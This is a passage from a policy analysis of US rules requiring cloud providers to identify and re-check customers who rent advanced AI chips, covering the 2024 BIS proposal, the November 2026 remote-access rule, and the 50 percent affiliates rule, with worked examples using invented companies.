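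On the other hand, a cloud provider probably has far fewer customers to watch. It could plausibly assign an employee to each customer who rents more than 512 chips, since it has usually had to negotiate with them, whereas Nationwide could not have done this for its 18 million customers. The assigned employee would need to see the signup file, the bills and any earlier warnings together, which nobody at Nationwide did when assessing Customer A in July 2020. The provider would also need to decide in advance which findings would make it restrict an account.

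Speed matters even more for computing than for money. HMRC recovered 97 percent of what it had paid Customer A because most of the money was still in the accounts. Nobody can recover computing that a customer has already used, although a provider might still stop the customer from downloading the result. With monthly alerts and investigation times like Nationwide's, a provider might not finish investigating a suspicious job until almost two months after the job began.

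## The 2024 US proposal to identify cloud customers

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, no US law required cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required every US cloud provider to do this for foreign customers. The rule would also have required later checks, but let each provider decide how often to make them.

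### The 2021 order and the scheme for AI compute

The proposal goes back to 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, when he signed the White House's *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*. The order was about hackers who rent American servers and doesn't mention AI. It gave the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, 180 days to propose identity checks for foreign customers. The checks were to cover opening an account and "the maintenance of an existing Account", so the idea of repeat checks was there from the start. The order also called for providers to record the internet (IP) address, date and time of each login, as evidence that the same person still held the account.

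The Commerce Department took three years to publish the proposal, missing its deadline by about two and a half years. It had asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21.

Egan and Heim focused on AI and proposed a much narrower rule. The government would require providers to identify only customers whose total computing passed a threshold, which could initially match the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. They expected this to cover only a handful of models. The government would revise the threshold regularly, and providers would report customers who fitted a high-risk profile.

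Egan and Heim's scheme bases its later checks on usage. A provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. It would cut off a customer who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, Tarnbrook's 4,096 chips would trigger the first warning after almost a year, and a customer's 48,000 chips would trigger it after about a month. Egan and Heim list no fixed dates for re-checking a customer's owners.

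They suggested that Commerce could build on the 2021 order, with light checks for all cloud customers and full due diligence above the compute threshold. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told Commerce to make foreign resellers identify their customers too, and to make providers report foreigners who trained certain large models. BIS proposed one rule to implement both orders, but its identity checks had no compute threshold.

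### Who would have had to identify whom

The rule would have applied to any US person or company that sold IaaS, including US resellers. BIS interpreted IaaS broadly to include free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. The rule would not have covered the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, which commenters had asked BIS to exclude in 2021, though a subsidiary that resold its parent's service might have counted as a foreign reseller.

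Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to obtain at least:

- the customer's name, address and the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access
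- for a company, the jurisdiction where it was organised and the names of its beneficial owners

The provider would have had to collect similar details about each foreign beneficial owner. It could then have verified identities with documents, other methods or both, as long as it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. BIS left out national identity numbers, which the 2021 order had listed, because it decided verifying them would be too burdensome.

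The 25 percent ownership test applied only to individuals. Tarnbrook is British, so an American provider would have identified both founders at signup. After the October sale, the provider would have had to trace ownership through the Singapore holding company and the Shenzhen manufacturer to find a person who held 25 percent or had substantial control. If the manufacturer's shares were widely held, the provider might have found only a senior executive. The proposal did not require information about the customer's parent company, which matters more under the export rules BIS has written since.

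The proposal was mainly meant to help providers and investigators identify customers. Tarnbrook would not have lost its account just for naming a Chinese owner. To exclude a customer, the Commerce Secretary would have had to impose a "special measure" against a particular foreign person or country, and the measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless renewed.

The proposal would have largely exempted American customers, which left a gap. BIS said in its explanation of the rule that a provider would have to verify an American customer's identity if a foreign owner joined later. But the draft text exempted an account from the whole rule once the provider had established that the customer and all its owners were US persons. That exemption would seem to cover the provisions through which the provider would have learned of the new owner.

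### What happened after signup

The draft's paragraph on periodic review required only that providers have risk-based procedures for making customers tell them about new beneficial owners and for "periodic continued verification" of the information customers had given. The certification form had a slightly broader question about how providers made customers report any change of ownership, including an owner's departure.

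BIS set no interval for the periodic checks, not even a maximum like the five years in the EU's banking rules, and no deadline for customers to report a sale. A provider could have chosen a long interval and defended it as suited to the risk, but BIS could have inspected the written programme and told the provider to fix it.

The table separates the one-time check from the duties that continued.

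| Duty | When it applied | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a foreign customer and its foreign owners | Once, before opening the account | Documents or other evidence |
| Identify a new beneficial owner | When the customer reported one | The customer |
| Confirm that the file is still accurate | Periodically, at an interval the provider chose | Whatever the provider chose to use |
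| Record IP addresses | At every login | The provider's own systems |
| Report the training of certain large models | Within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it | What the provider knew or had reason to know |
| Certify the identification programme | Every year | The provider's own records |

The provider would therefore have depended on Tarnbrook to report its own sale. If Tarnbrook did not report it, the provider might have found the new owner at its next periodic check, but the draft did not require the provider to consult a company register or any other outside source. The check could have been just a form asking Tarnbrook whether anything had changed.

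The login records depended less on the customer's honesty, although a customer could disguise its location. They were also the only part of the identity file that would have grown every day. However, the draft didn't specify what in those records should prompt a review. It also wouldn't have required a new check of the customer's owners if the customer went from 1,024 to 4,096 GPUs.

The training reports came closest to a usage trigger. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's project that met the technical conditions, even if it met them only after a change to the original plan. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and how the customer protected the finished model. BIS had not yet set the technical conditions, so it is impossible to say whether Tarnbrook's language model would have met them. Even if it had, the provider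 would have had to report the training run to the government but not repeat its identity checks.

### Customers who could not be identified

The proposal would have required each provider to write its own procedure for customers it could not identify. The procedure would have covered when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, when to close the account if the checks failed, and how legitimate customers could seek redress. The wording seems broad enough to cover an existing customer who failed a later check.

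The draft set no deadline for closing an unverified account, and it was unclear whether customers could use an account before they were verified. One provision called for verification before the account opened, while another let providers set terms for using it while they tried to verify the customer, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. BIS asked for comments on this. Providers would also have had to tell BIS each year how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified, when they planned to close them, and how they would stop the same people from opening new ones.

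### Resellers, annual certification and the exemption

The proposal would have allowed US providers to deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identification programme. If BIS asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider would have had ten days to supply it. A provider that learned a reseller had failed to run its programme would have had to take steps to close the account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

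It isn't clear whether foreign resellers would have had to re-check their customers. One provision applied the paragraph on periodic review to resellers, but two others omitted it from their lists of reseller standards. Tarnbrook would have become a foreign reseller when it began selling its spare chips. The firm that bought them might then have had its identity checked only once, at the start, and not even then unless the provider knew that Tarnbrook was reselling.

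Each year, the provider had to certify that it had reviewed its programme, updated it for new services and threats, and recorded how it resolved each failed identification. It could truthfully have certified this without having re-checked Tarnbrook that year. Wilful violations of the rule carried criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Providers could also have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. They would have had to watch accounts for warning signs, respond to any they found, and keep the list of signs up to date. BIS would have considered whether they shared analysis with other providers and cooperated with the police. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs. The exemption might have provided more continuous oversight than the main rule, because it would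 have replaced a check made mostly at signup with regular monitoring of what customers did.

### The government's estimate of the burden

BIS estimated that an employee would take 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the identity and keep the record. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and other internet companies, puts the cost of each check at $39. It also reports that BIS assumed each provider would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. A provider with 1,000 new accounts would spend about 330 hours and $39,000 a year on these checks.

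BIS estimated the annualised cost to the whole industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many firms the rule would cover. Its low estimate was 25 firms, and its high estimate of 1,837 included every US telecommunications reseller, though BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

The estimates in hours were:

- 245,229 hours to learn about the rule and to develop and start running the programmes
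- 84,494 hours to update and certify them each year
- 127,328 hours to educate foreign resellers and process reports from them and about foreign customers

BIS estimated the government's cost at $409,200, assuming each of 500 notifications would take two employees ten hours apiece at $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000. BIS said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

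The larger problem for ongoing checks is that the estimate left out re-checking existing customers, which the rule would have required. BIS based the cost of running a programme only on the number of new accounts multiplied by the time each would take. If a provider had 10,000 foreign customers and each re-check also took 20 minutes, yearly checks would take about 3,300 hours, ten times the upper estimate for new accounts. Checks every five years would take about 670 hours a year.

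### The objections and the replies

BIS received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected most directly to the later checks. It said that providers rarely, if ever, ask who owns a customer, that the answer is often commercially sensitive, and that keeping it current and verified would very likely be "practically impossible". That seems too strong for a provider with a few dozen very large customers, who already negotiate contracts with it, but it is easier to believe for a web host with a million small ones.

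The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo in which each KYC review took banks 31 to 210 days and cost them $500 to $4,500. Those days are probably elapsed time, and a bank's review covers more than BIS was asking for. Still, 20 minutes looks far too short for tracing Tarnbrook's owners through Singapore to Shenzhen. The coalition added that one member estimated a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

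Several groups doubted the checks would stop anyone dangerous. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, said attackers could use stolen identities, compromised passwords or false IP addresses. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and warned that they might enlarge the market for stolen identities. These objections are strongest for cheap servers that a hacker needs for a few days. Someone who wants thousands of GPUs for months has to get a false identity through a sales negotiation and keep paying large bills under it.

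BIS had heard the same doubt in 2021 and did not directly rebut it. But it did accept another request made that year, to let providers design checks around their own risks.

CCIA objected on privacy grounds that providers would have to collect personal information from everyone, including Americans, to find out who was foreign. It argued that this went beyond the president's emergency powers. It also feared that other governments would copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raises concerns about making providers collect and disclose information about their users. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) adds that hackers might attack providers to steal the identity documents. BIS had already answered that the information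 was either unprotected by European privacy law or covered by an exemption, but it did not explain the legal argument in detail.

BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, supported KYC if the government aimed it at the most capable AI models. It suggested limiting the training reports to customers with access to a very large amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, and having those customers file the reports themselves. It also wanted providers to certify their programmes only after a significant change, because most annual certifications would contain little new information. BIS had proposed that providers keep records for at least two years after an account closed or fell out of use, but BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days.

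BSA and CCIA preferred the abuse-deterrence exemption to identity checks but found it too uncertain to rely on. The draft set no deadline for BIS to decide on an application, and BIS could revoke an exemption at any time.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and BSA both warned that customers would move to foreign providers. The coalition thought business customers would be especially likely to leave, because they would have to provide information about their owners and keep it current. BSA worried more about the wait at signup, and asked BIS to let customers use their accounts while verification continued.

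Commenters in 2021 had given a similar warning about the special measures. BIS replied that it had tried to keep costs to US businesses low, and its draft required the Secretary to consider any significant competitive disadvantage before imposing a special measure. The reply did not address customers who might leave because of the ordinary identity checks. Egan and Heim had seen the same risk if the United States acted alone, and wanted it to persuade its allies to adopt matching rules. They also thought a high threshold would keep the burden small. The 2024 proposal instead covered small customers as well as large ones, so both bloggers and AI developers would have had a reason to consider foreign providers.

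### Legal status

The proposed rule was not yet binding, because BIS had not published a final version by 20 January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports and weakened the basis for the reseller duties. Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with the identity checks.

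Agencies normally answer comments when they publish a final rule, so the 2024 objections had also received no official reply by then. It is unclear whether BIS has since withdrawn the proposal or left it pending. The remote-access rule BIS issued in November 2026 is a separate export control.

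## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates transfers of advanced chips, whereas the 2024 proposal would have regulated how cloud providers deal with their customers. A company now needs a licence to supply these chips to an overseas data centre that will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts renting to Chinese companies on that scale. The rule does not itself require regular KYC checks, but a provider that stops checking customers after signup may not notice when it needs a licence.

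### Why renting out a chip was not an export

US export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country or change hands abroad. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written statement of how it reads its own rules, that supplying computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to these controls. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly concluded that a foreigner's remote use of software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

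The 2009 opinion had little to do with AI at the time, but it became important after the October 2022 chip restrictions because it let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could no longer freely buy.

BIS narrowed this gap slightly in May 2025 with guidance on AI training. It warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same could apply to a provider that already had the chips and used them this way. But a provider rarely knows what a customer will do with a finished model, so the guidance did not affect most commercial rentals.

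At the same time, BIS published a list of red flags for chip sellers. It advised them to find out when a new customer was incorporated, whether its parent company was in an arms-embargoed country, and whether the data centre had the infrastructure to run the chips it was ordering. These were mainly checks to make before a sale.

### The January 2026 rule asked for a list of remote users

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to apply for a licence to sell chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to show that the ultimate consignee, meaning the company that will receive the chips, will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from accessing them remotely. A qualified outside laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

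The applicant must also list the remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. BIS and the other reviewing agencies then decide case by case, using the information in the application.

Applicants must supply the list, but the requirement sets no date for updating it. Section 764.2(g), a general provision of the export regulations, partly fills this gap by treating whatever a person tells BIS as a continuing statement. The person must notify BIS immediately on learning that a material fact has changed or may change, so an applicant that learns of an important new remote user would probably have to report it.

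Like other event-driven duties, this one depends on the applicant learning of the event. The applicant is often the chip seller, who may never hear that a data centre abroad has taken on a new customer. The seller could write a reporting duty into the sales contract, and BIS can attach reporting conditions to a licence. Without either, the list may include only the users the consignee expected on the day of the application.

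### What section 744.24 requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has the Regulation Identifier Number (RIN) 0694-AK50, added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the public could comment on it. (It refers to AI as "super intelligence" throughout, following a presidential order.)

Under the section, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. Whether a licence is needed depends mainly on the following points.

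**The customer's headquarters.** The rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, wherever the company is registered. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Hong Kong. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore covered. A start-up that a Chinese citizen founded and runs in London is not covered unless its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the listed places. This test differs from the one in BIS's separate 50 percent affiliates rule, which BIS (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026.

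Access counts as significant above 12,000,000 TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. A provider therefore can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips across linked sites.

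US export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. It includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that sees a Chinese parent's name on the invoices and decides not to ask could therefore have "knowledge".

**Later changes in use.** Export law counts a change of end use or end user within one foreign country as an "in-country transfer", even if the chip never moves. This lets BIS regulate rentals without declaring them exports. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to a covered company two years after buying its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale.

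The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so renting through a reseller does not avoid it. Press reports had described such arrangements in the Megaspeed and INF Tech leasing cases. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Export regulations generally give the government up to 90 days to resolve an application, so an operator that applied on the first day might only just get an answer in time.

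BIS describes the new control as applying to overseas data centres. A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese-owned company that rents it there does not seem to trigger section 744.24. The 2024 proposal had nearly the opposite gap, since it covered American providers but left out their foreign subsidiaries.

### How many chips reach 12,000,000 TPP

BIS has used TPP since BIS (2023) revised the chip controls. The formula for one chip is:

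TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. Data sheets often list a higher speed for data in which many values are zero, but TPP is based on the ordinary "dense" speed.

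Since the data sheet has already counted each step twice, one can simply multiply its dense speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A customer therefore passes the limit with its 758th H100. The H200 has more memory but the same peak speed, so the number is the same.

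A GB200 combines two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs with an ordinary processor. Each GPU performs about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, or 10,000 trillion for the pair:

10,000 × 8 = 80,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 80,000 = 150

Exactly 150 GB200s reach the limit, and the 151st exceeds it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | First unit above it |
|---|---|---|---|
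| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758th |
| One Blackwell GPU in a GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 301st |
| GB200 (two GPUs) | 80,000 | 150 | 151st |
| GB200 rack with 72 GPUs | 2,880,000 | 4 | 5th |

The limit is low by the standards of the largest AI projects. Heim and Egan's very large training run would take more than ten years on 758 H100s. A customer can also exceed the limit without much discussion with the provider, because 301 Blackwell GPUs are now enough, and in 2023 customers usually had to negotiate only for more than 512 chips.

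TPP measures how fast the chips could run, so it does not accumulate over time as the running total in Egan and Heim's scheme would. A customer could rent 757 H100s for five years without passing the limit, but would pass it by renting 5,000 for a weekend.

### What the rule says about due diligence

In its summary of the rule, BIS says that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers to comply. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau.

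The duty to investigate is wider than the test for needing a licence. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a German company headquartered in Munich. That stake alone probably would not make the investor the company's ultimate parent, so the provider would not need a licence. But the provider should still find out about the investor, because its stake may later grow.

The summary sets no interval for repeating these checks, so each provider has to decide how often to do them. It has no equivalent of the EU's five-year limit for bank customers, and it omits even the "periodic continued verification" that appeared in the 2024 proposal.

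### A customer that grows past the limit

Corran Freight, an invented Irish company, plans delivery routes. Its ultimate parent is a logistics group in Guangzhou, and Corran disclosed this when it opened an account with a data centre near Dublin. In 2027 it rents H100s as follows.

| Month | What Corran does | H100s in use | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Rents its first 300 | 300 | 4,749,600 |
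| April | Rents 300 more | 600 | 9,499,200 |
| July | A second team opens its own account and rents 100 | 700 | 11,082,400 |
| September | The first team asks for another 100 | 800 | 12,665,600 |

The provider does not need a licence under section 744.24 until September, when supplying the last 100 chips would give a covered company significant computing power. It needs the licence before it agrees to supply them. September's order is smaller than January's, so an employee who looked only at the new order would see nothing unusual.

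To notice the problem, the provider has to add up the chips in both teams' accounts and any that Corran uses at linked sites. It also has to connect the total with the name of the parent, which it may have recorded in January and not checked since. A licence can take months, so a warning well before the limit would help. Egan and Heim suggested one at 80 percent of a threshold, which here would be the 607th H100. Under that rule, the provider would have reviewed Corran in July.

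Counting chips would not be enough, because customers upgrade to more powerful ones. If Corran had stayed at 400 GPUs all year but moved from H100s to the Blackwell GPUs used in the GB200, its total would have risen from 6.3 million TPP to 16 million.

The rule is less clear on whether a provider must add different customers' computing together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese-owned companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre. Neither comes near the limit, but together they have about 12.7 million TPP. BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster treat how to add up customers' computing as a main issue for public comments, and suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious provider would keep a total for all its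 covered customers as well as one for each.

The exception for recommender systems is another reason to re-verify customers. A Chinese-owned online retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to suggest products without the provider needing a licence, and then use some of them to train a language model. The retailer's parent company and the number of chips it rents would stay the same, so the provider would have to notice the change of purpose, which is harder to see from its billing records.

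### A customer whose owners change

If Tarnbrook's 1,024 GPUs are H100s in a data centre outside the United States, it has been using about 16.2 million TPP since June. This doesn't matter while its two owners are British. Once they sell to a company with a parent in Shenzhen, the provider appears to need a licence to continue, even though Tarnbrook has not rented any more chips.

If nobody tells the provider about the sale, it probably doesn't have "knowledge" and so may not have broken the rule. This discourages checking, because a provider that checks the share register every quarter will sooner or later find facts that oblige it to apply for a licence or cut off a paying customer. A provider that never checks may have a defence, although it would weaken if Tarnbrook's invoices began going to Shenzhen, or if BIS treated a complete lack of later checks as deliberate avoidance. BIS's call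 for robust due diligence suggests it would disapprove of never checking, but no interval is specified, so it is unclear whether a check every two years is enough.

To detect changes in ownership, a provider could require customers by contract to report a new parent company, and also run its own searches. It could focus the searches on customers near or above the limit, since a customer with ten GPUs cannot trigger the licence requirement on its own, whoever buys it.

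### Objections to the rule

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule is just as binding, because BIS issued it under its own name. But BIS staff will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, which may be harder because they did not draft the definitions.

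Morrison Foerster objects to BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, calling the claims "significant but contestable". A data centre operator might well contest them, because for 17 years BIS's published position was that supplying computing power was not subject to its rules. An operator that signed a long lease with a Chinese company on that basis now has 90 days to obtain a licence for the arrangement.

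BIS defends the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. Suppliers already needed a licence to ship these chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was in a third country, and BIS thinks it makes little sense to let the same company rent them. That is a good argument for closing the gap, but a weaker argument that earlier rentals were unlawful. The 90 days also give operators some protection, but do not guarantee them a licence.

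Operators may also complain that they could not comment before the rule took effect. Export rules are generally exempt from the usual requirement to consult first, and advance notice could have led Chinese companies to sign long leases beforehand. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule afterwards.

A determined customer could stay under the limit fairly simply, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, none of which would see more than 11.1 million TPP. Three separate clusters are a poor substitute for one large one when training a single model, but they would work well for running finished models or training several small ones. The rule seems to give providers no way to find out what a customer rents elsewhere. A customer that hides its parent company entirely would get past even a provider that adds up its own accounts correctly.

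Physical smuggling is another way around it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The November rule addresses this separately by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files certain reports. When other companies apply, BIS will be able to ask about their customers, though again mostly at the start.

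Enforcement abroad will depend a good deal on the supply of chips. An American fine may not worry a data centre operator in a country that does not cooperate, but the operator will eventually want newer hardware. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on chip sales on countries that tolerate evasion.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to a restricted item as well as its export or transfer. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

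The November rule achieves part of what the bill's supporters want, but it has to treat each covered rental as a transfer of chips. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself. This would make the control easier to defend if an operator argued in court that a chip that stays in the same rack has not been transferred. It could also let BIS regulate foreign customers who use chips inside the United States, where section 744.24 does not seem to apply.

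The main argument against the Act is that BIS could use its authority over remote access to regulate a great deal of ordinary cloud business. A narrow rule based on headquarters and a high TPP limit would affect few customers, but a broad one might revive the complaints about cost and privacy raised against the 2024 proposal. The Act would not itself require providers to re-check customers. BIS would have to write that requirement and decide whether to set the interval it left out in November.

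## The US 50 percent affiliates rule and changes of ownership

The November rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS also adopted a test based on shareholdings, the affiliates rule, in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later. If the rule returns, a customer could become a restricted user because somebody sold shares in one of its shareholders.

### The affiliates rule and its suspension

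The Entity List names companies individually. Before September 2025, its restrictions covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS had listed the subsidiary too. A listed company could therefore set up a new company and keep buying through it. Kharon, which sells ownership data, describes one such company that appeared a week after BIS listed Beijing E-Science.

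The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to end this with the affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Listed parties are those on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users, and some of the people and companies under Treasury sanctions. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. The rule does not cover US companies, whoever owns them.

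A supplier can break this rule without knowing who owns its customer, although what it knew affects the penalty. The rule therefore gives suppliers a reason to check ownership, whereas the data-centre rule may give a defence to providers that never check. A supplier that knows of any listed owner must work out the percentage of listed ownership, and if it can't, it must generally apply for a licence. BIS also treats a listed owner's significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a red flag that calls for further checks.

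BIS long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so a cloud provider would often have needed no licence under this rule even to serve a listed customer. The rule therefore most directly affects companies that ship chips to data centres. It matters to cloud providers mainly if their terms bar customers under US export restrictions.

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 and scheduled its automatic return a year later. On 23 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce with China would run until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to the same date. China extended the suspension of several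 of its own measures for two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return on 11 January 2027. Companies that listed parties already own would become restricted that day, even if their ownership had not changed. A provider could find these customers in its files if it had recorded ownership percentages during the suspension. If it had recorded only names, it would have to check its customers' ownership again.

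### The Treasury's older rule

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, has had a 50 percent rule in force since 2008. It concerns "blocked" persons, with whom Americans may do almost no business. The ban covers services as well as goods, so it applies to a US company that rents out chips.

According to the law firm White & Case, until August 2014 OFAC informally advised that a company was not automatically blocked if several blocked parties each owned less than half of it, even if their stakes added up to more than half. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) reversed this, and OFAC now adds the stakes together.

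Indirect stakes count in full or not at all. If blocked parties hold at least 50 percent of an intermediate company, OFAC treats all of that company's shares in the next one as theirs. If they hold 49 percent, none of those shares count. This can produce odd results, as two examples in Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) show:

- A blocked company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third. The third is blocked, although the first company's economic share in it is only 25 percent.
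- A blocked company owns 49 percent of a second company, which owns 60 percent of a third. The blocked company also owns the other 40 percent of the third directly. OFAC does not consider the third company blocked, although the blocked company's economic share in it is about 69 percent.

BIS has adopted the first result. When Davis Polk wrote, BIS had not explicitly adopted the second, but the firm expected a similar approach because BIS modelled its rule on the Treasury's.

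The two rules differ more in whose stakes they combine. BIS adds up the stakes of owners in all three of its categories, so 30 percent held by a company on the Entity List and 20 percent held by a listed military end user together reach the 50 percent threshold. The Treasury rule counts only the stakes of blocked owners, and most companies on the Entity List are there for export-control reasons and are not blocked.

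### Two share sales that restrict a customer

Ostrand Robotics, an invented Swedish company, opens a cloud account on 1 February 2027. This example assumes that the affiliates rule is back in force and that the provider's terms bar any company restricted under either rule. Ostrand's founders own 45 percent. Company A, which is listed, owns 30 percent, and Kestrel Holdings, a British investment company with no listed owners, owns the other 25 percent.

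The provider counts 30 percent listed ownership and accepts the customer. It should record A's stake as a red flag, because another 20 percent owned by listed parties would bring the customer under the rule.

On 10 May a second listed company, B, buys 40 percent of Kestrel. On 20 September it buys another 15 percent.

| Date in 2027 | B's stake in Kestrel | Part of Kestrel's 25 percent that counts | Listed owners' combined stake in Ostrand | Their economic share |
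|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 0% | None | 30% | 30% |
| 10 May | 40% | None | 30% | 40% |
| 20 September | 55% | All of it | 30 + 25 = 55% | 30 + (0.55 × 25) = 43.75% |

Ostrand becomes restricted on 20 September, when B completes its second purchase. Nobody has sold a share in Ostrand itself, and its founders may not know that anything has happened. A provider that multiplied the percentages along the chain would get 43.75 percent and wrongly conclude that Ostrand was still below the 50 percent threshold.

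Whether the Treasury rule gives the same date depends on which lists A and B are on.

| Status of A and B | BIS affiliates rule | Treasury rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the Entity List, neither blocked | Restricted from 20 September | Not blocked |
| A on the Entity List, B blocked | Restricted from 20 September | Not blocked, because only 25% counts |
| Both blocked | Restricted from 20 September | Blocked from 20 September |

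The table assumes that any blocked owner falls under a sanctions programme that BIS's rule covers. Under OFAC's guidance before August 2014, Ostrand would not have been blocked even in the last case, because neither A nor B alone owns half of it.

If the provider re-checked Ostrand only once a year, it would find the change on 1 February 2028, more than four months late.

### How a provider could learn of the sale

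Five kinds of event could prompt an earlier check. The speeds in the table are rough estimates, because there is little public evidence on how long each source takes to show a change of owner.

| Trigger | How quickly it shows a change | How reliable it is | Would it reveal B's purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer reports it | Within days, if the contract sets a deadline | Good if the customer is honest and knows its owners' owners | Only if Kestrel tells Ostrand |
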